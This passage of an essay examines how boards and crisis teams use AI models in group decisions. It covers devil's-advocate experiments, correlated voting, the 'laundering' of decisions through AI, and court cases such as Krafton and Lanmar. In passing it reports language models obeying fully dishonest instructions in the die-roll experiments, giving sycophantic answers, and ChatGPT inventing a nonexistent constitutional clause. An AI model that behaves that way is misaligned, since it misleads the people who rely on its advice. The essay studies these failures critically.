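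A board's situation is closer to the harder task. The directors all read the same papers from management, which usually favour one option, and nobody gives them a rule for weighing a lost customer against a cheaper factory. A current model might well do better than GPT-4o did, but a board shouldn't assume that getting everyone to speak will change what it decides.

### Devil's advocates, human and model

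Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate to keep them from agreeing too quickly, but everyone knows the advocate is playing a part. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that isolated the effect of this knowledge. Participants discussed how much compensation someone should receive and saw scripted arguments that seemed to come from other people. In some groups, one person argued for a much higher amount. The arguments were the same in each case, but some participants learned that this person sincerely held that view, and others that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

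*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes an earlier comparison in which a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. In the paper's own experiment, sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one whom the group knew to agree with the assigned position. Announcing the role may therefore be enough to weaken the argument. Nemeth says in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. But Nemeth also says that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

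An assigned advocate can still be better than none. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions on a hidden profile task than groups that talked freely. The groups with an advocate also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared devil's advocates with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two opposing plans. Among 25 groups with a complex planning task, those with devil's advocates produced better assumptions but took longer to write their plans, a delay that would matter to a crisis team.

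A model seems well suited to playing devil's advocate because no director has to risk a friendship by doing it. But directors have no reason to take its objections as sincere, since they all know that someone instructed it to disagree.

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of GPT-3.5 as a devil's advocate. People in 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with advice from a separate AI system that was often wrong. The four versions of the devil's advocate challenged either that system's advice or the majority's first opinion, and either asked a few questions at the start or joined in throughout. Only the version that challenged the AI's advice throughout made groups significantly more accurate, and the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.047, with four versions tested).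 Challenging the majority had no detectable effect.

The groups that became more accurate also rated their own performance lowest, and rated the information from their teammates as less precise and less useful. A board that judges a model's help by its directors' satisfaction might therefore drop the version that made the board more accurate. GPT-3.5 also repeated itself, and some groups began to ignore it. A current model would produce far better arguments, so the study's design is more useful than its effect sizes.

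None of the groups discussed above had a boss. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created a hierarchy in 24 Korean groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors' instructions favoured a safe choice of team leader or contractor, while the junior's favoured a bold one. The junior also believed that the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with a GPT-4o system that commented after every eight messages.

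In half the groups, the system wrote its own counterarguments, and juniors were more satisfied with the decision than they had been without AI. In the other half, the junior could also send the system private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. Juniors felt less safe disagreeing in these discussions than in those without AI (an average rating of 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3), although Lee and colleagues had expected them to feel safer. Some juniors watched the seniors dismiss their objection because it seemed to come from software ("It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said).

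Across all discussions, the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Only 12 juniors used each version, and the choices had no right answer, so the study can't show whether the seniors should have listened. It does suggest a risk in using a model to raise a nervous director's objection anonymously. If colleagues discount whatever the model writes, they will also discount the objection, without knowing that one of them holds it.

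### Five directors, one model

Chiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups over-relied on AI more than individuals did. Over-reliance weakens a group's main advantage, which is that its members make different mistakes.

Suppose five directors vote on whether an acquisition is sound. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are, which has a probability of

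10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Now suppose that all five board members ask the same model, which is also right 70% of the time, and vote as it suggests. The board is then right 70% of the time, because all five votes reflect the same opinion.

Not everyone has to follow the model for this to happen:

| Directors who follow the model | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
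| None or one | 84% |
| Two | 78% |
| Three or more | 70% |

If three directors on a five-person board follow the model, they form a majority, and the other two cannot change the result. This is plausible, given that people who consulted the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's study accepted about 80% of its wrong answers.

The board also loses disagreement as a warning sign. Five independent directors would vote unanimously 17% of the time and would be right in almost 99% of those cases. If all five follow the model, they are always unanimous but right only 70% of the time, so a chair who takes their agreement as reassurance would be badly misled.

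Real directors are not independent. They read the same papers and may all defer to the same chief executive, so 84% is too optimistic for most boards even without a model. The model may also be much more accurate than any one director. If it is right more than 84% of the time, a board would do better to follow it than to rely on five independent votes. A model could well be that accurate on some forecasting questions, but nobody has a comparable figure for acquisitions.

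A board that doesn't know how accurate the model is could treat its answer as one vote out of five, alongside four directors who decide before seeing it. Assuming that each director is right 70% of the time and that the five votes are independent, a model that is right 90% of the time would give a majority that is right 89% of the time, almost as often as the model alone. If the model is right only 70% of the time, the majority would still be right 84% of the time. The board would lose this protection if the directors read the model's answer first and shifted their views towards it.

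### Evidence from companies

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a large field experiment on teams at Procter & Gamble, the household goods company. The researchers randomly assigned 776 of the company's professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI, during one-day online workshops in 2024. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants had to propose a product for a real need in their own business unit, and the researchers measured the quality of the proposals and how participants felt about the work. Four of the eleven authors work for Procter & Gamble, which has also given money to Harvard Business School, where several of the others are based.

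Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it, but Córdova and colleagues note that pairs with AI did not perform significantly better than pairs without it. A model may therefore add less to a group than to a person working alone, perhaps because a colleague already provides some of the same help.

AI also reduced the differences between specialists. Without it, research staff suggested more technical products and commercial staff more commercial ones, while people with AI proposed a balance of both. That balance is useful for someone working alone but may be less useful on a board, which wants its finance director to notice things that the others don't. The experiment also differed from board work because participants invented products rather than choosing between options, and pairs can't form majorities or isolate a dissenter.

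The case of Giesswein, an Austrian maker of wool shoes with $85 million in revenue, is closer to a board's work but much weaker as evidence. Researchers from the BCG Henderson Institute, the consulting firm BCG's think tank, joined a series of the company's executive meetings starting in October 2023. The company was making several large decisions, including one about outsourcing all its production. In one type of intervention, the researchers gave ChatGPT the agenda and asked which questions the team should discuss. They also asked it for arguments for and against outsourcing, then showed the executives the output when the meeting reached that item.

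The researchers judged each intervention by interviewing the two brothers who run the firm. These interviews can show whether the brothers found the model helpful, but not whether the executives raised more objections or made better decisions. The study also had no similar company without AI for comparison.

The most detailed account of AI in a real boardroom is *The AI director that never cast a vote* (2026), from the Institute of Directors in New Zealand. It reports a talk by Brandon Hutcheson of the technology company HSO about an unnamed European company, almost 200 years old and mostly owned by one family. The company's board had to decide on a €140 million plan to automate two plants and on what to do with €600 million in reserves.

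For the first six months, the AI only collected records, including meeting recordings and directors' private notes. These showed that two long-serving executives had written more than 80% of the forward-looking figures, and that revenue forecasts were 12% too high on average. On contested items, one director in three had written down doubts without voicing them. Hutcheson said that finding this required traceable records rather than AI.

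The AI then monitored every board meeting. It made no recommendations but measured how long people spoke, how often they challenged each other and how quickly they agreed. Afterwards it reported these patterns without naming anyone. Within four meetings, the two most talkative people's share of speaking time fell from nearly two thirds to well under half. The board took about twice as long to agree on contested items and sent two recommendations back for more evidence.

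Hutcheson also said that the gap between directors' private notes and what they said aloud almost disappeared. The directors may have begun to voice their doubts, but they knew that the AI was reading their notes, so some may have stopped writing them down. Being measured may also explain the changes in speaking time, because people often behave differently when they know someone is measuring them. A person with a stopwatch might have had the same effect. The figures come from someone whose company works in this field, and there was no comparison group.

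The automation decision best shows what the AI and the directors each contributed. The AI traced much of the board's reluctance to a project that had failed 20 years earlier and appeared 17 times in a decade of minutes. It also identified that skilled workers were retiring faster than automation could replace them. But its analysis omitted how much the nearby town depended on the plant, the largest employer for a hundred miles. A third-generation family director raised this, and the board approved the full programme over four years instead of three.

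## When does AI assistance only make a decision look well examined?

The family-owned European company changed its automation plan after a director raised a problem that the AI had missed. Another board could collect just as much analysis for a plan that its chief executive would never have altered, and its papers might look even better because they would contain no doubts. That board would be using the analysis to launder the decision. Honest use differs only in that an unwelcome answer could have reached the directors and affected what they did.

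Nobody can check what would have happened if the model had objected. But using a model only to make a decision look well examined tends to leave traces that a chair, an auditor or a court can look for.

### Five ways to do it

Suppose a chief executive has settled on buying a competitor for £400 million and wants the board's approval. The simplest way to make the decision look well examined is to ask a model for the strategic reasons to buy and attach the answer. The request itself is not dishonest. Barristers write one-sided arguments every day, and a board can learn a lot from the best case for a deal if it also reads the best case against. But the chief executive misleads the board by presenting the one-sided paper as an "independent AI assessment". A sycophantic model may give a biased answer to a neutral question too, but here the chief executive has asked for a one-sided answer and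 then hidden the request.

A chief executive can also ask a neutral question again and again until the model recommends buying. Suppose the model recommends buying 70% of the time when a deal is sound and 30% of the time when it isn't, and the board starts at even odds. One honest run that favours the deal should raise the board's confidence to 70%. If the staff are willing to try five times, they will get at least one favourable answer for 99.8% of sound deals (1 − 0.3⁵) and 83% of unsound ones (1 − 0.7⁵). The favourable answer should then raise the board's confidence only to

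0.998 / (0.998 + 0.832) ≈ 0.55

A board that doesn't know about the other runs will still treat the answer as 70% reliable. The calculation assumes the runs are independent. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time, the staff gain little by repeating the question and would have to reword it instead.

A single run is sometimes enough to make a decision look well examined. If the model gives four reasons to buy and three to wait, the board paper can include only the reasons to buy. Every sentence in the paper still came from the model, so anyone who asks whether the AI wrote it can truthfully be told that it did.

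Length can also make a decision look carefully examined. A 90-page analysis used to show that somebody had spent weeks on the problem, which was some evidence of care even if nobody read to the end. A model can now produce one in minutes. Directors short of time may then have another model condense it to two pages, so that no person has written or read the full analysis.

The last method is used after a deal fails, when the chief executive explains that the AI recommended it. That may be true, but the chief executive chose the model, wrote the question and decided to act on the answer.

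| Method | Sign of laundering | Sign of honest use |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for support | The prompt contains the conclusion, and the board sees only the answer | The paper's title says that it argues one side, and the board also gets the other |
| Rerunning until the answer suits | Nobody can say how many times the staff asked | The staff report every run, including those that disagreed |
| Showing only the favourable part | The paper has no reservations, and nobody can produce the full answer | The full answer is attached, with someone's reply to each objection |
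| Treating length as diligence | Nobody in the room can answer a question about page 40 | A named person can explain the main figures and what would change them |
| Blaming the model afterwards | The model first appears as the decision-maker once the deal has failed | The minutes recorded at the time who decided and why |

The timing of an assessment is another useful sign, especially for crisis teams. An emergency committee can order an evacuation at noon and have a model write a careful assessment of the options at 12:05. The assessment could still help the committee find a mistake, but it can't have informed the order.

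Each of these signs can mislead. Staff may forget how often they ran a prompt, and an honest review of a good plan may lead to no changes. ChatGPT may have echoed the Finnish board's strategy simply because the strategy was good.

A long series of decisions gives better evidence of whether reviews are honest than any single decision does. If honest reviews change one proposal in five, the chance that 20 in a row would change nothing is only about 1% (0.8²⁰). An investment committee might approve 20 proposals in a year, but a board that makes one large acquisition in a decade will never have such a series, so it has to rely on the prompts, the dates and the people who can answer questions.

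### Hiding behind a machine, and taking the blame for one

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) argues that people commit a closely related wrong when they obscure their own moral responsibility by handing part of a decision to a technology and letting it stop others from demanding an account of the results. One of its cases is a school district in Houston that used a private company's secret formula to score its teachers. The district chose to rely on the scores when deciding whom to dismiss, but teachers who asked why they had been selected were given only a score they had no way to check.

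Agency laundering differs from what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine behaves so unpredictably that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The Houston district remained responsible, but the formula made it harder for the teachers to argue that it was.

The concept also differs slightly from laundering a decision, which means using the model to look less responsible for it. A chief executive can cite a model's approval before the vote to make a deal look well examined, then use the same document to blame the model after the losses. In both cases, the chief executive credits the model with qualities, such as neutrality or expertise, that nobody has checked.

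Blame can also land on someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left confused pilots to fly the plane by hand. Much of the blame went to the pilots, although the automation had contributed to both the situation and their lack of practice in handling it.

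After a failed acquisition, the person nearest the model might be the analyst who ran the prompt. The chief executive could first blame the model and then, when asked why it was wrong, blame the analyst who "should have checked". Non-executive directors could be blamed in the same way if policy requires the board to review all AI output but its members receive 500 pages of it on a Friday night. Elish, like Rubel and colleagues, reasons from cases, so their work explains how responsibility can shift but not how often it does.

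Experiments provide some evidence that delegating to a machine makes people more willing to cheat. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), published in *Nature*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people roll a die and report the result, with higher numbers earning more money. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the result themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

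| How people instructed the machine | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| They wrote exact rules for what to report | About 75% |
| They chose the data it would learn from | About half |
| They set a goal between accuracy and profit | 12% to 16% |

People cheated more when they could give vaguer instructions. Someone who sets the goal to "profit" never has to write "if I roll a two, report a six". Similarly, a chief executive who tells a model to "make this as compelling as possible" doesn't have to ask it to omit the customer who may be about to leave.

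In further experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or another person to carry out. They did not always ask the models to cheat more often than they asked people to, but the models were far more likely than people to obey a fully dishonest instruction. Warnings written for the specific task made the models less likely to obey, but usually did not stop them entirely. These were older models, and three of the four that Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested later objected to inventing an explanation for a customer. A model's refusal to lie is still only a partial protection, because a chief executive can make a decision look well examined using only true statements.

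Reporting a die roll is also very different from persuading a board. The participants stood to gain small sums, had no reputation at stake and didn't have to face colleagues who might ask questions. The experiments support the idea that a vague instruction makes dishonesty more comfortable, but they don't show how many executives would use a model this way.

### Don't consultants do this already?

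A sceptic could reply that companies have always been able to buy an opinion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) lists, among others, accountants who review financial statements, consultants who judge whether bonuses are fair and investment banks that advise on transactions. Directors often have a legal incentive to use them, because relying on an expert can protect a director from liability. A bank that gets most of its fee only if a deal closes is hardly a neutral judge of it, while a model at least earns nothing from the acquisition.

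The reply is right that laundering is old, but models make it easier. Asking five banks for an opinion and suppressing four of them takes months, is expensive, and leaves four banks that know what happened. Asking a model five times takes a few minutes, and no outsider knows about the discarded answers. A consultancy also puts its name on its report, can refuse the work, and can be sued if the work is careless. A model has no reputation to protect, and its developer doesn't know about the deal.

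However, a model may be easier to audit than a consultant. A chief executive can steer a consultant over lunch without leaving a record, but has to type any request to a model, which can leave a transcript for others to check.

A Delaware court case shows how much a chatbot transcript can reveal. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 and later tried to avoid paying a $250 million earnout, an extra payment that depends on how a business performs after its sale. According to *The CEO's Chatbot History At Trial* (Levine and Medina, 2026), Krafton's chief executive consulted ChatGPT and, at its suggestion, set up a task force called "Project X" to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. The company then dismissed the studio's key employees, accusing them of deliberate dishonesty.

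In March 2026 Vice Chancellor Lori Will found that Krafton had followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations. She ordered the company to reinstate the studio's chief executive and extended the period for earning the payment, according to eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT's Recommendations Key in Defendant's Strategy to Take Over Plaintiff Company* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026) reports that the chat sessions strengthened the evidence that the official reasons for the dismissals were a pretext.

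The Krafton case supports the sceptic's point about auditing, because the court could compare ChatGPT's advice with what the company later did. But the evidence also included emails and Slack messages. The chats came out only because the other side sued, so nobody can count the logs that were never disclosed. The case isn't an example of laundering a decision through a model, because Krafton did not use ChatGPT's approval to impress anyone.

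American courts also disagree about when someone must hand over such chats. *Are AI Legal Chats by Non-Lawyer Officers and Directors Discoverable?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) contrasts two federal rulings from February 2026. A court in New York held that prosecutors could obtain a criminal defendant's chats with a consumer version of Claude, which the defendant had used without a lawyer's direction. A court in Michigan reached a different result in another case. Levine and Medina explain that the question never arose for Krafton's chats because people at the company had already circulated them on Slack.

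The possibility that logs will be disclosed could discourage boards from using a model honestly. If a board asks for the best arguments against a deal, goes ahead and loses money, the log will list warnings that the directors appear to have ignored. A cautious lawyer might advise the board not to ask. Miller and Rosenblum kept no written record of their premortems on defence strategies for a similar reason. If the board asked only for supporting arguments, the log would look better in court, unless someone read the prompts and saw that the board had requested only one side.

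### The Star case and private reliance on summaries

The best-known judicial remarks on directors and AI come from *ASIC v Bekier* [2026] FCA 196, a case that was not about AI. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, sued the directors and several executives of the casino group The Star over how they had handled money-laundering risks and other matters. Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court gave judgment on 5 March 2026.

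The non-executive directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read all of their board papers, which were very long and often arrived late. Justice Lee rejected this. Directors control what they receive, he wrote, and "cannot rely upon an inability to cope with the volume of information". He complained that a board pack had once been a modest bundle of papers but now resembled "an electronic publishing project", in a passage that AICD's *AI and board reporting* quotes. (AICD is the professional body for Australian company directors.)

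He then turned to directors who use AI to shorten the board pack. Shadow AI Watch (2026) quotes his remark that it would be "jejune to deny" that many directors use AI informally to prepare. He wanted boards to discuss this use and adopt formal policies instead of quietly tolerating it. At paragraph 1956, he found "nothing inherently objectionable" in such help, according to the extracts in Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*. He was concerned about a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries without any agreed policy. He wrote that technology can help a director understand the papers, but "it cannot displace judgment".

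AI assistance can easily make a decision look better examined than it was when directors read summaries privately. If seven directors each read a different two-page summary of a 500-page pack, the minutes will show that the board considered the pack, and nobody reading them will know about the summaries. Deloitte's survey suggests that even the person who keeps the minutes may not know.

The remarks were obiter, meaning that they did not decide who was liable and that later courts may find them persuasive but don't have to follow them. The court dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors, and ASIC's *26-040MR Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) records that the regulator will not appeal that result. The court found that the former chief executive and the former chief legal and risk officer breached their duties, for example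 by failing to tell the board about serious risks, and both are appealing. None of these findings depended on AI. The disputed conduct came before a 2022 inquiry into the company, and so before ChatGPT existed.

The judgment's discussion of minutes may matter just as much for decisions that only look well examined. The non-executive directors did not give evidence in person, so Justice Lee relied heavily on documents, especially signed minutes. He found in them "little by way of sustained scrutiny" and said they left him uneasy, but the claims against these directors still failed. Directors may generally rely on management, so a board can examine a decision rather poorly and still meet its legal duty. A clean legal record therefore doesn't show that the board examined the decision well.

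If judges look to minutes for signs of scrutiny, a model that writes or tidies the minutes can supply those signs. A small edit could turn "the board noted the paper" into "the board discussed and challenged the paper", and a court reading the minutes years later would struggle to notice. Knowingly making that change could be an offence in Australia, where company law forbids materially false or misleading minutes. The change could also happen by accident, because a model asked to make rough notes sound professional may write what minutes usually say.

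In *AI in the boardroom: what Australian courts are telling directors*, Neely (2026) suggests a good test of whether AI assistance only made a decision look well examined. The test is whether a stranger reading the minutes could tell the AI's analysis from the directors' own reasoning.

### ChatGPT as a legal adviser

A smaller Australian case did involve a chatbot directly. Lanmar, a private company, had three equal shareholders. Two of the people behind it, Drebber and O'Connor, wanted to remove the third, Landes, and asked ChatGPT how to do it. ChatGPT treated Landes as an underperforming employee and cited a clause of the company's constitution that did not exist, according to Neely. Landes replied in writing that he was a director, not an employee, but the other two carried on.

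In July 2026 Justice Ashley Black of the New South Wales Supreme Court found that directors of Lanmar had oppressed Landes, a fellow shareholder, meaning that they had treated Landes unfairly in running the company. The judge wrote that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on corporate law (quoted in Australasian Lawyer, *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*). The case is *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, formally *In the matter of Lanmar Pty Ltd (No 2)* [2026] NSWSC 800 (Cole and Cooper, *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*).

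The two directors seem to have believed the advice, so this looks more like overreliance than laundering, but it still shows how a chatbot can make a plan look prepared. They had a procedure and a clause to cite, but nobody had checked that the clause was in the constitution. An honest examination would have stopped at Landes's reply, which pointed directly to the mistake. Following a chatbot's advice did not protect the directors from the finding.

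### Can software count as an expert?

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where Section 141(e) of the corporate law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on what its officers, employees and board committees present. As quoted in Richmond Journal of Law and Technology's *AI In The C-Suite* (2026), the section also covers reports from "any other person" if the directors reasonably believe the subject is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

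A language model doesn't fit those words easily, because it isn't a person in the ordinary sense and has no profession. A board could argue that it relied on the company that supplied the model, but a general chatbot's developer has not offered an expert opinion on this particular acquisition. California law poses a similar problem. According to an article on JD Supra, it protects reliance only on listed kinds of people, such as competent employees, lawyers and accountants. The article raises the question of whether a report produced by AI could qualify.

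The wording has an obvious loophole. If the finance director presents a model's analysis as a report from the finance department, the board is relying on an officer, which section 141(e) plainly covers. Directors who don't know that a model was involved would probably keep their protection. The law could therefore give boards a reason to prefer not to know where an analysis came from, even though knowing would help them examine it better.

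Good faith sets some limit on this. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) argues that Delaware law protects informed reliance on competent experts but not blind reliance. On that view, directors don't need to understand how a model works internally, but they must make an honest effort to check and supervise it. A director who has seen the model invent a customer and then accepts its next report without checking it would be in a weak position.

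Under the business judgment rule, courts in several countries also hesitate to second-guess business decisions that directors make honestly and with adequate information. The rule applies only if the director actually made a judgment. In the Star case, the chief executive tried to rely on it and failed because, by his own account, he had not considered the matter. A director who copies a model's conclusion without thinking about it could face the same objection.

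*Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026), a lecture by the Chief Justice of New South Wales, addresses this problem. According to the law firm Simpson Grierson, Bell considered it "extremely doubtful" that the rule would protect a director who simply adopts an AI tool's advice. The lecture does not bind any court, but directors so far have little basis for expecting a chatbot's advice to give them the same legal protection as an investment bank's.

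### An AI director with a vote

In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that its board had a "digital independent member" with voting rights, called SKAI. This goes much further than attaching a model's report to the board's papers. SKAI analyses regulations, other documents and the board's decisions since 2008. Ospanov explains in *AI joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors* that the fund's only shareholder appointed it.

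The fund's chief executive says SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. Birchall also reports that the country's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. The law firm Stevens & Bolton says English law would not allow such an appointment.

The main difficulty is calling SKAI "independent". An independent human director has no job in the company and can resign in protest. SKAI has no job there either, but people choose its model, instructions and the documents it sees. If those people answer to management, SKAI's vote could repeat management's view while counting as an outside check. Training it on the board's past decisions could have a similar effect, since it might learn to approve what the board usually approves.

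None of this shows that the fund is using SKAI only to make its decisions look well examined, since SKAI might vote against proposals and give good reasons. The fact that it votes on every item is no evidence either way. A more useful record would list the items on which SKAI disagreed with the majority, what the other directors did next, and who had written its instructions. It would also need to be clear who is accountable for SKAI's vote if a decision goes badly, because nobody can sue or disqualify software.

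### Ministers, records and the right to an explanation

SKAI also raises this problem in government, because Kazakhstan's prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chairs the fund's board. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, from the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, describes a meeting where SKAI took part in reviewing the fund's results and progress on the president's instructions for large infrastructure projects. An "independent" system's vote on a president's projects could be politically useful regardless of the quality of its analysis.

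In many parliamentary systems, ministers answer to parliament for all their department's decisions, including those made by officials. This makes it harder for a minister to blame a subordinate, and it should make it equally hard to blame a model. But saying "the AI assessed every option" may discourage follow-up questions where "my officials assessed every option" would not, because members of parliament know how to question officials. They can ask an official what instructions the minister gave, but they would need the prompts to find out what instructions a model was given.

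The United Arab Emirates' AI cabinet adviser raises this issue on a much larger scale, since it is meant to assess every subject the cabinet considers. If the public learns only that the assessments took place, it can't tell whether they changed the cabinet's plans. A few published examples of advice that ministers rejected, with their reasons, would help outsiders more than a description of the system.

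Private use creates the opposite problem, because the official record omits advice that may have mattered. An official's advice to a minister usually leaves a document that an inquiry can find, but a minister who asks a chatbot for a second opinion on a phone may leave nothing in the department's files. Freedom-of-information laws reached only some of Peter Kyle's exchanges. Many governments also keep cabinet papers secret for decades, so a model's advice to a cabinet could stay hidden far longer than Krafton's chats did.

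People affected by a public decision often have more at stake than a company's shareholders and fewer ways to avoid the consequences. A shareholder who distrusts a board can sell, but a Houston teacher who distrusted the formula could still lose a job because of it. That gave the teacher a particularly strong claim to know who had decided and on what grounds. A family whose town an emergency committee chose not to evacuate has the same claim. If the committee says it followed the model, the family still needs to know who used the model, what information about the dam they gave it, and whether anyone in the room disagreed.

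## Which safeguards improve the decision?

A full record would have told the family below the dam who used the model and whether anyone disagreed, but it wouldn't have improved the committee's choice. Of the safeguards meant to improve decisions, the best tested is having people write down their own answer before they see the model's. This usually makes them accept fewer of the model's mistakes, but their decisions are seldom better on average, because they also reject more of its good advice. Results are more encouraging when people must give a written reason for accepting or rejecting each piece of advice, or when they earn money for right answers and learn immediately whether they were right.

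In the table below, a direct test is an experiment that compared people's decisions with and without the safeguard. An indirect test measured something closely related, such as what the model wrote. None of these experiments used a real board or crisis team.

| Safeguard | Failure it targets | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written individual judgements first | Anchoring and overreliance | Time, and some good advice rejected | Direct tests, mixed results |
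| Written reasons for accepting or rejecting advice | Overreliance | A few minutes per point | One direct test, on students |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Anchoring and overreliance | Slower decisions | Direct tests that conflict |
| Required sources | Invented or distorted facts | Somebody has to open them | Indirect tests |
| A facilitator model that gives no answer | Members keeping knowledge to themselves | Interruptions | Direct tests that conflict |
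| Neutral and reversed wording | Sycophancy | More to read | Indirect tests, on models |
| Several models | One model's own errors | More to read, and false reassurance | Indirect tests |
| Planted errors | Careless checking | Preparation, and the risk that a false figure escapes | Argument only |
| Rewards and feedback | Careless checking | Needs questions with known answers | Direct tests, on puzzles and trivia |
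| Full prompt logs | Laundering | Legal exposure | Argument only |
| Disclosure in minutes | Laundering | Legal exposure | Argument only |
| Later scoring of forecasts | Lack of feedback | Months or years of waiting | Argument only, for boards |

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements, a technique psychologists call cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. In the study, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

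When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 49% of the time without its help, 8% when they saw its suggestion immediately, and 27% with a forcing device. Forcing recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. But across all the questions, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). People also rated the most protective designs lowest. Those who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from forcing than others did.

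*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from three experiments. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Delaying the advice, or showing it only on request, did not significantly change overall accuracy.

One of the three experiments, in which people answered alone and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, shows why. The figures in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* imply that, for every 1,000 pairs of faces, the AI would judge 75 wrongly and 925 correctly. Of the 75, people would first get 56 right but switch to the AI's wrong answer on about 9 of them. Of the 925, people would first get 98 wrong and keep their wrong answer on about 40 of them. So they would lose about four times as many correct answers by ignoring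 good advice as by accepting bad advice.

A board can't calculate whether deciding before it sees the model's advice would make its acquisition decisions more accurate, because it doesn't know how often the model is right about acquisitions. Deciding first may slightly reduce accuracy if the model is excellent, but protection against bad advice is more valuable if the model is mediocre or one mistake would be ruinous. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, supports this, because judging first helped mainly when the AI's recommendation was wrong.

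Forcing can also fail outright. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing devices did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric assessments of violence risk. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made people rely on the AI more, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. A crisis team that has to click through a warning before every answer will probably stop reading the warnings.

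Adding other safeguards to a written first answer may not help much. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer difficult logic questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, then showed them advice from GPT-4o and let them answer again. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer, some had its uncertain words highlighted, and some gave guidance without stating the answer. These safeguards reduced overreliance, but they generally reduced useful reliance too. Only the disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the model than after they made the right one.

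The broadest survey of this research is *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in April at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. It analysed 56 studies and concludes that people need to engage with advice to rely on it sensibly, that engaging takes effort, and that researchers have largely neglected realistic decisions. A companion review of 22 studies, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), found mixed results, with a positive effect on appropriate reliance in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. These numbers are rough because the review counted some conditions, such as a harder task, as interventions. Cognitive forcing was among the interventions with a positive effect. But 20 of the 22 studies used lay people, about half of whom worked on tasks unrelated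 to anything they knew.

Experience may only partly protect directors from a model's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced readers from 80% to 20%. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms had all been right, which may have made all the readers less careful. A board could become less careful in the same way after a year of good results with its model.

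### Giving a reason

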